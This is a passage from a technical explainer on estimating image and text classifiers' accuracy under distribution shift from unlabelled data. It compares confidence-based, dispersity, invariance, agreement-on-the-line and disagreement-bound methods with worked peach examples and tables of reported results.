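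The team compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy on five tasks. They also predicted how the version that did best in ordinary conditions would be affected by a coloured cloth, a small toy, a large toy and an unfamiliar object that the robot had to handle. The Pearson correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, which is promising but based on only these four changes. The simulation correctly predicted that the unfamiliar object would cause the most trouble and the toys the least.

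Its predicted success rates were too low, so it was better at comparing conditions and policies than at estimating the success rate itself. It was least informative about how policies handled unfamiliar objects, because all the policies did badly with them. Unlike a distance, the videos can also show why a policy fails. In one, the robot was told to put a pink brush in a bowl but reached for a banana, a more familiar object.

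## Estimating accuracy from one network's outputs on unlabelled data

A developer can estimate a network's accuracy in new conditions by running it on an unlabelled sample from those conditions and using the probabilities it outputs. This looks more convenient than measuring how far the new images lie from the training data, because each answer already comes with a confidence, whereas a distance still has to be converted into an accuracy. Most of these estimates need only the network's outputs on the sample and on an ordinary labelled held-out set.

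### Average confidence

The simplest estimate is the average of the confidences:

$$\hat a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j p_j(x_i)$$

Suppose a network classifies ten photographs of peaches from a new shop with confidences of 0.98, 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.74, 0.69, 0.66, 0.60, 0.58 and 0.51. The average confidence is 0.75, so the estimated accuracy is 75%.

This estimate relies on the network staying calibrated in the new conditions, but it is usually too confident there. *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* (2018) gives examples in which a network confidently misclassifies images from age groups, breeds and species missing from its training data. The softmax contributes because its probabilities must sum to one over the classes the network was trained on. A network trained only to classify peaches as good or spoiled has to divide its probability between those two classes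 even if the photograph shows a tomato.

A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides every score by a constant $T$ before the softmax. Scores of 2 and 0 give a confidence of 0.88 with $T = 1$ and 0.73 with $T = 2$. Developers choose $T$ on labelled held-out data. In tests by Garg and colleagues, temperature scaling reduced the error of average confidence from 18.1 to 6.0 percentage points on natural variants of ImageNet, and from 33.5 to 12.8 points on satellite images. These errors are still large, and a $T$ chosen in the old conditions may not suit the new ones.

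### Difference of confidences

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, use only the change in average confidence and subtract it from the held-out accuracy:

$$\hat a = a_{\text{old}} - (\text{conf}_{\text{old}} - \text{conf}_{\text{new}})$$

Suppose the network was right on eight of ten held-out photographs, with confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94, 0.92, 0.89, 0.85, 0.78, 0.67 and 0.53, which average 0.85. Average confidence is 10 points lower in the new shop, so the estimated accuracy there is 80% − 10% = 70%.

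This corrects for overconfidence that stays constant. Confidence on the held-out data was 5 points above accuracy, and the estimate is right only if that gap is the same in the new shop. If the gap has grown to 15 points, the estimate is 10 points too high.

Guillory and colleagues therefore also fitted a straight line that converts the drop in confidence into a drop in accuracy, using artificially corrupted images with known labels. They tested it on twelve ImageNet networks. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points:

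| Estimate | Other types of corruption | Natural shifts | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy, unchanged | 33 | 23 | 87 |
| Average confidence | 7.6 | 9.2 | 47.6 |
| Difference of confidences, with the line | 3.9 | 5.0 | 38.9 |

The natural shifts included newly collected photographs, video frames, sketches and artistic renditions. They reduced accuracy less than the corruptions did, but their effect was harder to predict. The Fréchet distance, also converted with a line, matched the 3.9 points on corruptions but did worse than average confidence on natural shifts. The two measures would have looked equally good if tested only on corruptions.

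The estimate is useless on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because they mislead ImageNet networks, where its error was 39 points. Fitting the line on natural shifts instead of corruptions reduced the error to 29 points, which is still far too large. The line also helped less for networks trained with artificial corruptions, perhaps because their confidence responds differently to the images used for fitting.

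### The threshold method

Garg and colleagues count confident answers instead of averaging the confidences. Their method, average thresholded confidence, chooses a threshold $t$ so that the share of held-out inputs above it equals the held-out accuracy. The estimate is the share of new inputs above the same threshold:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[c(x_i^{\text{old}}) > t] = a_{\text{old}} \qquad\qquad \hat a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[c(x_i^{\text{new}}) > t]$$

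Here $c$ is the confidence, and the bracket is 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. The network was 80% accurate on its ten held-out photographs, so two of them must fall below the threshold. A threshold of 0.70 works because only 0.67 and 0.53 are lower. In the new shop, five of the ten confidences are above 0.70, so the estimate is 50%. For the same photographs, average confidence gave 75% and the difference of confidences gave 70%.

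The two held-out photographs below the threshold need not be the two that the network got wrong. In any set of inputs, the error of the estimate is

$$\hat a - a = \Pr(\text{confident and wrong}) - \Pr(\text{doubtful and right})$$

where "confident" means above the threshold. The choice of $t$ makes the two probabilities equal on the held-out data. If they stay equal in the new conditions, the estimate is correct, even for a badly calibrated network. If confident mistakes become more common and doubtful successes do not, the estimate is too high.

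Garg and colleagues prove that the balance holds in a simple model. Each input has a true signal, which always determines the correct answer, and a shortcut, which usually agrees with that answer. The network relies on both. If the shortcut becomes less reliable, accuracy and the estimate fall by the same amount. But if the inputs with the strongest true signal disappear, the method can overestimate accuracy, because some of the low-confidence correct answers may disappear with them while the confident mistakes remain.

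In their experiments, they also tried replacing confidence with negative entropy, which takes all the probabilities into account. The table shows the errors of that version, in percentage points, with temperature scaling for every method:

| Images | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, natural shift | 6.9 | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 11.9 | 11.1 | 3.9 |
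| ImageNet, natural shift | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 8.5 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| Living-17, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new kinds | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |

Living-17 groups living things into 17 broad classes. The "new kinds" belong to the same classes but were missing from training, such as an unfamiliar breed in a class of dogs. The threshold method was still the best of the three on them, but it was off by 11 points, and by 18 on another collection of this type.

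### How spread out the predictions are

Under distribution shift, a network often starts to give nearly every input the same answer, which cannot be detected from its confidence. Researchers detect this by measuring dispersity, which is how evenly the predictions are spread over the possible answers. To calculate one such measure, class entropy, they average the predicted probabilities over the whole sample and take the entropy of the result.

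The nuclear norm reflects both confidence and dispersity. One writes the probabilities as a matrix $P$ with a row for each of the $n$ inputs and a column for each of the $k$ answers, then adds up its singular values $\sigma_r$, which measure how far the rows extend in independent directions:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_r \sigma_r(P)}{\sqrt{\min(n,k)\,n}}$$

For four photographs of peaches, the measures come to:

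| The network's four answers | Average confidence | Class entropy | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two good, two spoiled, all certain | 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Two good, two spoiled, confidence 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Four good, all certain | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Undecided about all four | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |

Average confidence is the same for the first and third rows, and class entropy does not distinguish certainty from complete indecision. The nuclear norm has a different value in each of the four cases.

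A related method, confidence optimal transport, measures how much the network's probabilities would have to change to become definite answers in a fixed proportion. If the network is certain that all four peaches are good, but the fixed proportion is half good and half bad, two of the four answers have to change, so the estimated error is 50%.

In 2025, Deng and colleagues compared twelve scores on artificially altered images. The table shows how well a straight line fitted the relationship between each score and a network's accuracy across many altered test sets ($R^2$, averaged over several networks). Class transport distance is a dispersity measure that compares the frequencies of the predicted classes with equal frequencies.

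| Score | CIFAR-10 | Bird species | ImageNet, corrupted | ImageNet, 3D effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of confidences | 0.902 | 0.745 | 0.874 | 0.953 |
| Threshold method | 0.902 | 0.761 | 0.859 | 0.985 |
| Class transport distance | 0.965 | 0.970 | 0.931 | 0.875 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.992 | 0.989 | 0.981 | 0.975 |

The nuclear norm was the most consistent method. For ConvNeXt on corrupted ImageNet images, its fit was 0.967, compared with 0.409 for the threshold method. Natural shifts, including sketches and photographs of objects in unusual settings, also fell close to the nuclear norm's line, but some fell further from the lines for the threshold method and the difference of confidences.

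But the comparison favours scores that need a fitted line to convert them into accuracies. The nuclear norm is one such score, and fitting its line requires labelled results from altered datasets, whereas the threshold method gives a percentage directly.

Deng and colleagues also used the scores to rank different networks on the same unlabelled test set. These are Spearman rank correlations with observed accuracy:

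| Test set | Difference of confidences | Threshold method | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs) | 0.988 | 0.994 | 0.939 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.955 | 0.981 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-10 with noise | 0.228 | 0.220 | 0.939 |
| DomainNet (several visual styles) | 0.684 | 0.706 | 0.919 |
| Camelyon17 (tumours in tissue) | 0.046 | 0.111 | 0.772 |

The threshold method ranked the networks almost perfectly on the new photographs but barely better than chance on tissue images, although both were natural shifts. The nuclear norm was slightly worse in the easy cases and much better in the hard ones, so it is the safer choice when a developer cannot tell whether a case is easy or hard.

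Measures that use dispersity rely on every answer being about equally common. When Deng and colleagues made some classes rarer in corrupted ImageNet images, average confidence and the difference of confidences still followed accuracy closely, but the measures based on dispersity alone did badly at every level of imbalance. The nuclear norm became less reliable when the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as frequent as the most common one. In the first greengrocer's shop, where 90% of peaches are good, a perfect network would call 90% of them good and receive a poor score because its answers were uneven.

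### Whether answers survive small changes

Neighbourhood invariance measures how often a network keeps its answer when the input changes slightly. Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, make ten altered copies of each unlabelled input and record the share that receive the most common answer:

$$\mu(x) = \max_j \frac{\text{number of copies with answer } j}{\text{number of copies}}$$

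If the network labels eight copies of a peach photograph good and two spoiled, the value is 0.8. The score for a dataset is the average over its inputs. For text, the alterations include replacing words and translating a sentence into another language and back.

Ng and colleagues tested over 3,000 networks on more than 100 pairs of training and test domains. The table gives Kendall rank correlations with accuracy in the new domain. The rows for text are for RoBERTa, a pretrained language network, and both columns show the best version of each method:

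| Test data | Neighbourhood invariance | Threshold method |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs and digits | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Product reviews | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Drug reviews | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Clinical notes | 0.54 | 0.35 |

The advantage was largest on drug reviews, whose medical vocabulary was missing from the training data. However, the threshold method did better at comparing different architectures on product reviews (0.67 against 0.59). Neither method worked well for a simpler text network on clinical notes, where correlations were at most 0.25 for invariance and −0.11 for the threshold method.

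How well the method works depends heavily on the choice of alteration. Varied changes to colour, shape and position worked well for images. But when Ng and colleagues compared networks with the same training data, erasing random patches reduced the correlation from 0.75 to 0.21. On clinical notes, replacing words at random reduced RoBERTa's correlation from 0.54 to 0.01. A developer without labels would not know which alteration to use.

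Invariance also has to be converted into an accuracy. Ng and colleagues did this by fitting a line to labelled results of other networks on the same new dataset. The resulting errors were often only 1 to 4 points, but the threshold method didn't use those labelled results, so the rank correlations are the fairer comparison. High invariance also doesn't guarantee high accuracy, because a network that gives every input the same answer is perfectly invariant.

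### Using the scores before the softmax

The softmax keeps only the differences between a network's scores. Scores of 2 and 0 therefore give the same probabilities as scores of 7 and 5, although the network may be right more often when its scores are near one pair than near the other. A single confidence threshold also ignores which class the network predicted, even if its "spoiled" predictions are more often correct than its "good" predictions at the same confidence.

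Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025), in *ALSA*, therefore learn from labelled held-out data where correct and incorrect answers tend to lie among the raw scores. They place reference points, called anchors, in the space of scores. Each anchor has a position $a_j$, a strength $q_j$, which is positive near correct answers and negative near incorrect ones, and a number $v_j$ that controls how quickly its influence fades. For an input with scores $z$, the probability of a correct answer is

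$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid z) = \text{sigmoid}\left(\sum_j q_j\, e^{-v_j^2\, d(z,a_j)^2}\right)$$

The sigmoid turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. If no anchor has much influence on an input, the method treats the answer as a random guess, with a probability of one divided by the number of classes. The estimated accuracy is the average of these probabilities over the sample.

The distance $d$ depends only on the direction of the score vector, so (2, 0) and (20, 0) receive the same probability, although the network's confidence is 0.88 for the first and almost 1 for the second. The method therefore loses information about the scale of the scores that the softmax keeps, although it recovers some information that the softmax discards.

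These are the errors that Liu and colleagues report, in percentage points:

| Data | Shift | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Threshold | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | Natural | 4.8 | 4.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | Natural | 3.6 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-10-C | Corruption | 6.6 | 6.4 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-100-C | Corruption | 9.5 | 7.8 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| Amazon reviews | New subgroups | 3.7 | 2.2 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
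| Office-31 | Different image source | 38.7 | 34.5 | 41.6 | 7.8 |
| Scientific papers | Later years | 9.1 | 3.7 | 25.3 | 1.3 |

The threshold method was better on corruptions and ImageNetV2, but the anchors were better on the other shifts and their largest error was much smaller. Treating unfamiliar inputs as guesses may explain part of the anchors' advantage on Office-31, where the other three methods were off by more than 30 points.

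On the papers from later years, the threshold method's estimates for one network had a correlation of 0.95 with its accuracy across years but were wrong by 20 points on average.

### A foundation model as a second source

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* adds a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data, to avoid relying only on the tested network's outputs. The foundation model is CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a written description, such as a class name.

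CLIP's raw similarities are too even to serve as probabilities. The method therefore finds a temperature that makes them as close as possible to the tested network's probabilities on the unlabelled sample. It then averages the two sets of probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident source. With $p_j$ for the tested network's probabilities and $r_j$ for the averaged ones, each input receives the score

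$$s(x) = \sum_j p_j(x)\,r_j(x)$$

Suppose the network gives "good" a probability of 0.88. The score is 0.73 if CLIP also gives "good" a probability of 0.70, but 0.59 if CLIP gives "spoiled" a probability of 0.70. A threshold chosen on held-out data, as in Garg and colleagues' method, converts the scores into an estimated accuracy.

The table compares the errors in percentage points. The middle column is a version of confidence optimal transport that also uses a threshold.

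| Data | Threshold on confidence | Transport with threshold | With CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, natural shift | 12.0 | 12.0 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 14.1 | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| ImageNet, natural shift | 2.5 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 2.6 | 2.1 | 4.8 |
| Handwritten digits | 10.3 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| Average of all 18 test groups | 8.5 | 6.7 | 6.5 |

CLIP helped most on CIFAR-10, under both natural shift and corruption. The method had the lowest error on 6 of the 18 test groups, but its average error was only 0.2 points lower than that of the transport method, which needs no foundation model. With SigLIP, a similar foundation model, the average error was 7.3 points.

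A control experiment suggests that the information from CLIP accounts for only part of the gain. When random probabilities replaced CLIP's, the average error was still 8.1 points, slightly below the 8.5 of the ordinary threshold method. Treating CLIP's answers as the correct labels gave a larger error of 10.3 points. A second model is most likely to help when it performs well on the subject, and developers of specialised medical or industrial systems may not have one that does.

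### Why every estimate needs an assumption

The ranking of the methods can reverse between studies. On handwritten digits, Garg and colleagues found an error of 3.5 points for the threshold method and 14.8 for average confidence. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, which used different networks, found 13.8 for the threshold method and 2.0 for average confidence. Refining the methods cannot remove this problem entirely, because networks with different accuracies can produce the same outputs.

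Suppose a greengrocer and a jam maker buy peaches from the same crate. In ten photographs, six peaches have no spots and are all good, and the other four have spots. The network classifies the six as good and the four as spoiled.

| | Correct answer for the spotted peaches | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Greengrocer | Spoiled | 100% |
| Jam maker | Good | 60% |

The inputs, confidences, dispersity, invariance and CLIP's outputs are the same for both buyers, so any method that uses only these must give both the same estimate, however many photographs there are. An estimate of 80% would be wrong by 20 points for each buyer, and any other estimate would be further off for one of them.

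Garg and colleagues showed more generally that accuracy can be worked out only if a single $p(y \mid x)$ fits everything the developer knows and assumes. If two fit, some network has a different accuracy under each, yet any method must return the same number for both.

They conclude that estimating the accuracy of an arbitrary network is as hard as finding the best possible one. In the crate example, someone who could estimate the accuracy of both "spotted peaches are spoiled" and "all peaches are good" would know which rule the buyer uses and could apply it.

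The estimates can still be useful, because many real shifts leave the relation between input and answer mostly unchanged. Even then, a method can fail because its own assumption is wrong, for example the assumption that confident mistakes and low-confidence correct answers balance out. Unlabelled data cannot confirm such an assumption, so testing it requires a small labelled sample from the new conditions.

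### Changed class frequencies and small samples

Even a pure label shift can make the threshold method inaccurate. Suppose a network is right on 95% of good peaches and 60% of spoiled ones, and 92% of the good and 87% of the spoiled ones score above the threshold. In a held-out set with 90% good peaches, both the accuracy and the share above the threshold are 91.5%, so the threshold looks well chosen. If half the peaches in the new shop are spoiled, accuracy falls to 77.5%, but the estimate falls only to 89.5%. The network's accuracy on each kind of peach is unchanged, but spoiled peaches, on which it often makes confident mistakes, are now more common.

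Liu and colleagues give this as a reason to trust the same confidence more for some answers than for others. Developers who know the new class frequencies can also reweight the held-out examples to match before choosing the threshold.

Small samples also add error. With ten held-out photographs, any threshold between 0.67 and 0.78 leaves two of them below it. In the new shop, a threshold of 0.68 gives an estimated accuracy of 60%, while 0.75 gives 40%. A larger held-out set narrows this range of thresholds, but the number of new inputs matters too. If half of all inputs in the new conditions are above the threshold, the share above it in a random sample has a standard error of 16 percentage points with 10 inputs, 5 with 100 and 1.6 with 1,000.

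Neighbourhood invariance also needs a reasonably large sample. Its correlation with accuracy weakened as Ng and colleagues reduced the test set from 2,000 product reviews to 10. However, using one altered copy of each review worked almost as well as using 100. When computing power is limited, it is better to test more inputs than to make more copies of each.

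## Estimating accuracy by comparing several networks

A developer who has several networks for the same task can compare them instead of judging each one by its own outputs. This is useful because, across many networks, accuracy before a shift often predicts accuracy after it very closely, even when the shift makes every network less accurate.

### Accuracy on the line

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Researchers had tuned networks on the original test images for about ten years, so the networks might have done well only on those images. The new images came from the same sources, and their labellers followed the original instructions.

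Every network did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But their order hardly changed, and a straight line described the ImageNet results well:

$$a_{\text{new}} = 1.11\,a_{\text{old}} - 20.2\%$$

For example, the network ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on the old images. The line predicts 66.7% for this network on the new ones, and its actual score was 67.0%. The slope is above 1, so the better networks lost less accuracy, which is the opposite of what excessive tuning would cause. Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, accuracy returned almost to its original level.

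A line fitted to percentages cannot be right everywhere. The one for CIFAR-10 has a slope of 1.69 and an intercept of −72.7%, so it predicts a negative accuracy for any network below 43%. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, therefore fit the line on the probit scale:

$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{new}}) = s\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{old}}) + b$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses this, turning 50% into 0 and 90% into 1.28. With a slope $s$ of 0.9 and an intercept $b$ of −0.5, a network with 90% accuracy before the shift has a transformed value of 0.9 × 1.28 − 0.5 = 0.65 after it, which $\Phi$ converts to a predicted accuracy of about 74%. For a network with 95% accuracy before the shift, the prediction is about 84%, so a gain of 5 points before the shift corresponds to a gain of more than 9 points after it.

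Miller and colleagues tested this on several kinds of shift, with neural networks and older methods such as nearest neighbours:

| Shift | Models | Fit of the line ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, another new test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet, new test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| Household objects, new lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
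| Wildlife cameras in new places, pretrained networks | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places, trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

In five of the shifts, they also varied the training time, the amount of training data and the settings. These changes moved a model along the same line. When a line like this holds, a developer can choose the network with the highest held-out accuracy and expect it to be the most accurate in the new conditions too.

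This relationship does not always hold. On images of tissue from a new hospital (Camelyon17), networks with 95% held-out accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance level) to 95%. Measuring this spread required labels from the new hospital, as does fitting $s$ and $b$.

### Disagreement as an estimate of error

Unlabelled data can show how often two networks disagree, but not whether either is right. If each network is wrong on 10% of inputs, their disagreement rate can range from 0%, if they always make the same mistakes, to 20%, if they are never wrong on the same input.

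Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that the disagreement between two networks is usually close to their error. They trained the same architecture twice on the same data, changing only the random starting weights or the order of the examples. The error on ordinary test data was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement. Nakkiran and Bansal had observed something similar in 2020, but with networks trained on separate datasets, which requires twice as much labelled data.

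Calibration can explain why the disagreement rate matches the error rate. Suppose someone trains many networks in this way, and 70% of them call a certain kind of peach good. Two randomly picked networks then disagree about such a peach with a probability of 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. If the group is calibrated, 70% of these peaches are good. The probability that a peach is good but a randomly picked network calls it spoiled is 0.7 × 0.3, and the probability that it is spoiled but the network calls it good is 0.3 × 0.7, so the expected error rate is also 42%.

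The proof applies to any distribution on which the group is calibrated, including a new one. But *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) shows that calibration can deteriorate as disagreement rises, which is when a developer most needs the estimate. Checking calibration on new data also requires labels.

Under distribution shift, disagreement between networks had mixed results as an estimate of error. Jiang and colleagues trained pairs of networks on one of four styles of picture (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and tested them on the others. With pretrained networks, disagreement roughly matched the error except when networks trained on photographs were tested on cartoons or sketches, or networks trained on sketches were tested on photographs. Disagreement underestimates the error when networks share their mistakes. Two networks that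 have both learned that spotted peaches are spoiled never disagree in the jam maker's shop, although both are wrong about 19% of its peaches.

### Agreement on the line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use agreement to find the line instead of treating it as an estimate of accuracy. They compared hundreds of networks on more than 20 test sets. Where accuracy before and after the shift fell on a line, so did the agreement between pairs of networks, and the two lines had almost the same slope and intercept. Agreement needs no labels, so a developer can estimate the accuracy line as follows:

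1. For every pair of networks, measure how often they agree on the held-out data and on the unlabelled sample from the new conditions.
2. Convert these shares to the probit scale and fit a line.
3. Check that the pairs lie close to the line. If they do not, the accuracies probably do not lie on a line either.
4. Put each network's held-out accuracy into the formula to predict its accuracy in the new conditions.

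Here is an invented example with three networks:

| Pair | Agreement on held-out data | Agreement in the new conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 88% | 71% |
| A and C | 84% | 65% |
| B and C | 80% | 60% |

The line through these points has a slope of about 0.9 and an intercept of about −0.5. If network A has a held-out accuracy of 90%, its predicted accuracy in the new conditions is again 74%.

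This simple version gives the same prediction to any two networks with the same held-out accuracy. A refined version also uses each pair's own agreement. Writing $u$ for accuracy and $g$ for agreement, both on the probit scale, it sets up one equation for each pair of networks $i$ and $j$:

$$\frac{u_i^{\text{new}} + u_j^{\text{new}}}{2} = g_{ij}^{\text{new}} + s\left(\frac{u_i^{\text{old}} + u_j^{\text{old}}}{2} - g_{ij}^{\text{old}}\right)$$

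All the terms on the right of the equation are known, and three or more networks give enough equations to solve for the accuracies on the left. If a pair of networks agrees less in the new conditions than the line predicts, the equation lowers the accuracy estimate for that pair.

The table shows the average errors of the refined version in percentage points, next to the threshold method from the previous section and the plain use of agreement as an estimate of accuracy:

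| Shift | Fit of the agreement line ($R^2$) | Agreement on the line | Threshold on confidence | Plain agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, new test set | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (new test set) | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| CIFAR-10, artificial snow | 0.974 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Tissue images | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |

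The errors were small for most shifts with a good fit, and the poor fits correctly indicated larger errors on the tissue images and the wildlife cameras. The method also worked better than the threshold method for networks with low accuracy. Even where the fit was poor, it was more accurate than the other methods in the table, except on the wildlife cameras, where average confidence had a slightly smaller error of 4.5 points.

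For CIFAR-10.2, the agreement line fits almost perfectly but lies above the accuracy line. For a network with 90% held-out accuracy, the agreement line predicts 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, and the accuracy line predicts 76%. A good fit therefore does not guarantee that the two lines coincide. Baek and colleagues cannot fully explain why they usually do. The match seems to be specific to neural networks, because the accuracy of random forests and other older methods follows the accuracy line, but their agreement follows a different one.

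Deng and colleagues point out that many methods of this kind need several networks or changes to the network, which limits where developers can use them. A developer with only one network can save copies of it during training and compare those. When Baek and colleagues tried this, their accuracy estimates were off by an average of 2.2 points for a network on a new CIFAR-10 test set and 3.6 points for one on the new ImageNet test set.

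Developers usually adapt a foundation model, a large pretrained network, to their task with a little extra training, known as fine-tuning. Networks fine-tuned from the same foundation model start from the same weights, so they may share most of their mistakes and agree too often. Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, compared three ways to make these networks differ: random starting weights for the new output layer, a different order of the training examples, and different subsets of them. Only the random starting weights reliably brought agreement onto the accuracy line. Using several foundation models pretrained on different data could also work.

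### Bounds from a network trained to disagree

Agreement-on-the-line estimates accuracy, but the estimate may be too high. When a system's accuracy must not fall below some level, a lower bound that is rarely wrong is more useful. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) derives such a bound by training a second network, the critic, to agree with the first on known data and disagree with it as often as possible on new data.

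Let $\varepsilon_S(h,h')$ and $\varepsilon_T(h,h')$ be the shares of old and new inputs on which $h$ and $h'$ disagree. The disagreement discrepancy is the difference:

$$\Delta(h,h') = \varepsilon_T(h,h') - \varepsilon_S(h,h')$$

If $y^*$ is the rule that gives the correct answers, disagreeing with $y^*$ is the same as being wrong. The network's error in the new conditions is therefore exactly $\varepsilon_S(h) + \Delta(h,y^*)$. Nobody knows $y^*$ for the new inputs, but nature did not choose it to make this particular network fail, whereas the critic's training does aim for the largest possible discrepancy. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of $y^*$. With $n_S$ old and $n_T$ new inputs, and an accepted chance $\delta$ that the bound fails, this gives

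$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \Delta(h,h') + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S + 4n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S\,n_T}}$$

where the first two terms on the right are measured on the samples. Suppose a network has a held-out error of 10%, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of the old inputs and 28% of the new ones. The discrepancy is 25 points. With 5,000 inputs of each kind and $\delta = 0.01$, the last term is 4.8 points, so the error should be at most 39.8%. With only 68 new inputs, as in some of the tests, the last term alone is at least 18 points.

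In the yellow lamp example, this bound improves on that of Ben-David and colleagues, which reached 126%. The critic is a linear classifier. If its inputs include the colour of the light, it can match the network's answers under white light and classify every peach as spoiled under yellow light. It then disagrees with the network on the 82% of new peaches that have no spots, and the bound is 92% without the sampling term, which is still nearly useless. But if the critic's only inputs are the network's scores, and the network ignores colour, the critic cannot distinguish the two shops. The discrepancy is then zero and the bound is 10%, which is the true error.

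Restricting the critic to the scores makes the bound tighter but riskier, because a critic with less information may miss a real way for the network to fail. The bound fails for the jam maker's shop with either kind of critic. The discrepancy there is zero and the bound is 10%, but the true error is 19%.

*ODD* (overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy; Mishra and Liu, 2025) changes how the critic is trained. If some of the new inputs look just like old ones, the original method trains the critic to both agree and disagree on the same kind of input, which can make it disagree more than necessary, even on old data. *ODD* uses a domain classifier to weight each new input by the estimated probability that it came from the new conditions. Familiar-looking inputs then contribute little to training the critic to disagree. The method assumes that the network does at least as well on those inputs in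 the new conditions as it did in the old ones.

They compared both versions on eleven datasets. A bound "held" if the network was at least as accurate as predicted. The average error is in percentage points. The last column is for networks with domain-adversarial training, which makes the embeddings of old and new inputs hard to tell apart.

| Method | Average error | Held | Held, domain-adversarial training |
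|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on confidence | 6.6 | 29% | 20% |
| Original bound, critic sees the embedding | 28.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Original bound, critic sees the scores | 15.3 | 99% | 75% |
| Overlap-aware, critic sees the embedding | 25.4 | 99% | 93% |
| Overlap-aware, critic sees the scores | 11.9 | 93% | 73% |
| Overlap-aware, scores, no sampling term | 9.4 | 49% | 20% |

The threshold method was closer on average but overestimated accuracy in 71% of cases. The original bound on the scores almost never overestimated it but was about 15 percentage points too low, so a network with 80% accuracy might get a guarantee of only 65%. This can be enough to approve a system that needs 60%, but many good systems would be rejected.

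The overlap-aware version reduced this pessimism by about 3 points but was less reliable. The researchers had set the accepted chance of failure to 1%, yet the bound on the scores failed in about 7% of cases. Mishra and Liu suspect that this version sometimes overestimates the overlap between old and new data.

Domain-adversarial training causes more failures for a reason Rosenfeld and Garg predicted. A critic that agrees with the network on old inputs and disagrees on new ones can be used to tell the two sets of inputs apart. Training that removes the difference between them from the embedding therefore also prevents the critic from finding a large discrepancy, whether or not the network has become more accurate.

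The critic's training has another weakness. It cannot maximise disagreement directly, so it minimises a smoother loss instead. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that with more than two possible answers, minimising the original loss may not give the largest discrepancy, even with unlimited data. The loss compares the critic's score for the network's answer with the average of its other scores, although a single higher score is enough for disagreement:

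| Critic's scores (the network's answer first) | Does the critic disagree? | Original loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, −5 | Yes | 1.31 | 0.02 |
| 1, 0.9, 0.9 | No | 0.74 | 0.44 |

The original loss is lower for the critic that agrees, so training favours the wrong one. Marchant and colleagues propose $-\ln(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the critic assigns to the network's answer. In tests on 130 combinations of shift and network, their loss found the largest discrepancy almost 80% of the time. Underestimating the discrepancy makes the bound look tighter than it should be. Even with the new loss, the bounds failed more often than they should have when the accepted chance of failure was small.

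### When the line breaks

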